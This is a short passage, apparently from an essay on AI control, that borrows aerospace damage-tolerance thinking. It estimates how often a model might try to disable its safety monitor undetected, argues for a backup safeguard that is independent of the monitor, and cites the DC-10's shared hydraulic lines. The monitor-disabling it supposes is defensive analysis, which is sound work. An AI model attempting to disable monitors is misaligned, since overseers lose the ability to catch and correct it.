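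For mechanisms that nobody has found, the laboratory can borrow the damage-tolerance approach and assume that the worst flaw its tests could have missed exists. If 10 million tests show no attempt to disable the monitor, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10 million, or 60 attempts a year. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attempt to about one in ten, another safeguard would have to stop all but one in 600 attempts.

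That safeguard has to work even when the monitor fails. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems, and its manufacturer had told the FAA that a single engine failure was extremely unlikely to affect more than one of them. But all three had lines in the tail, close enough together for one broken engine disc to disable them all.
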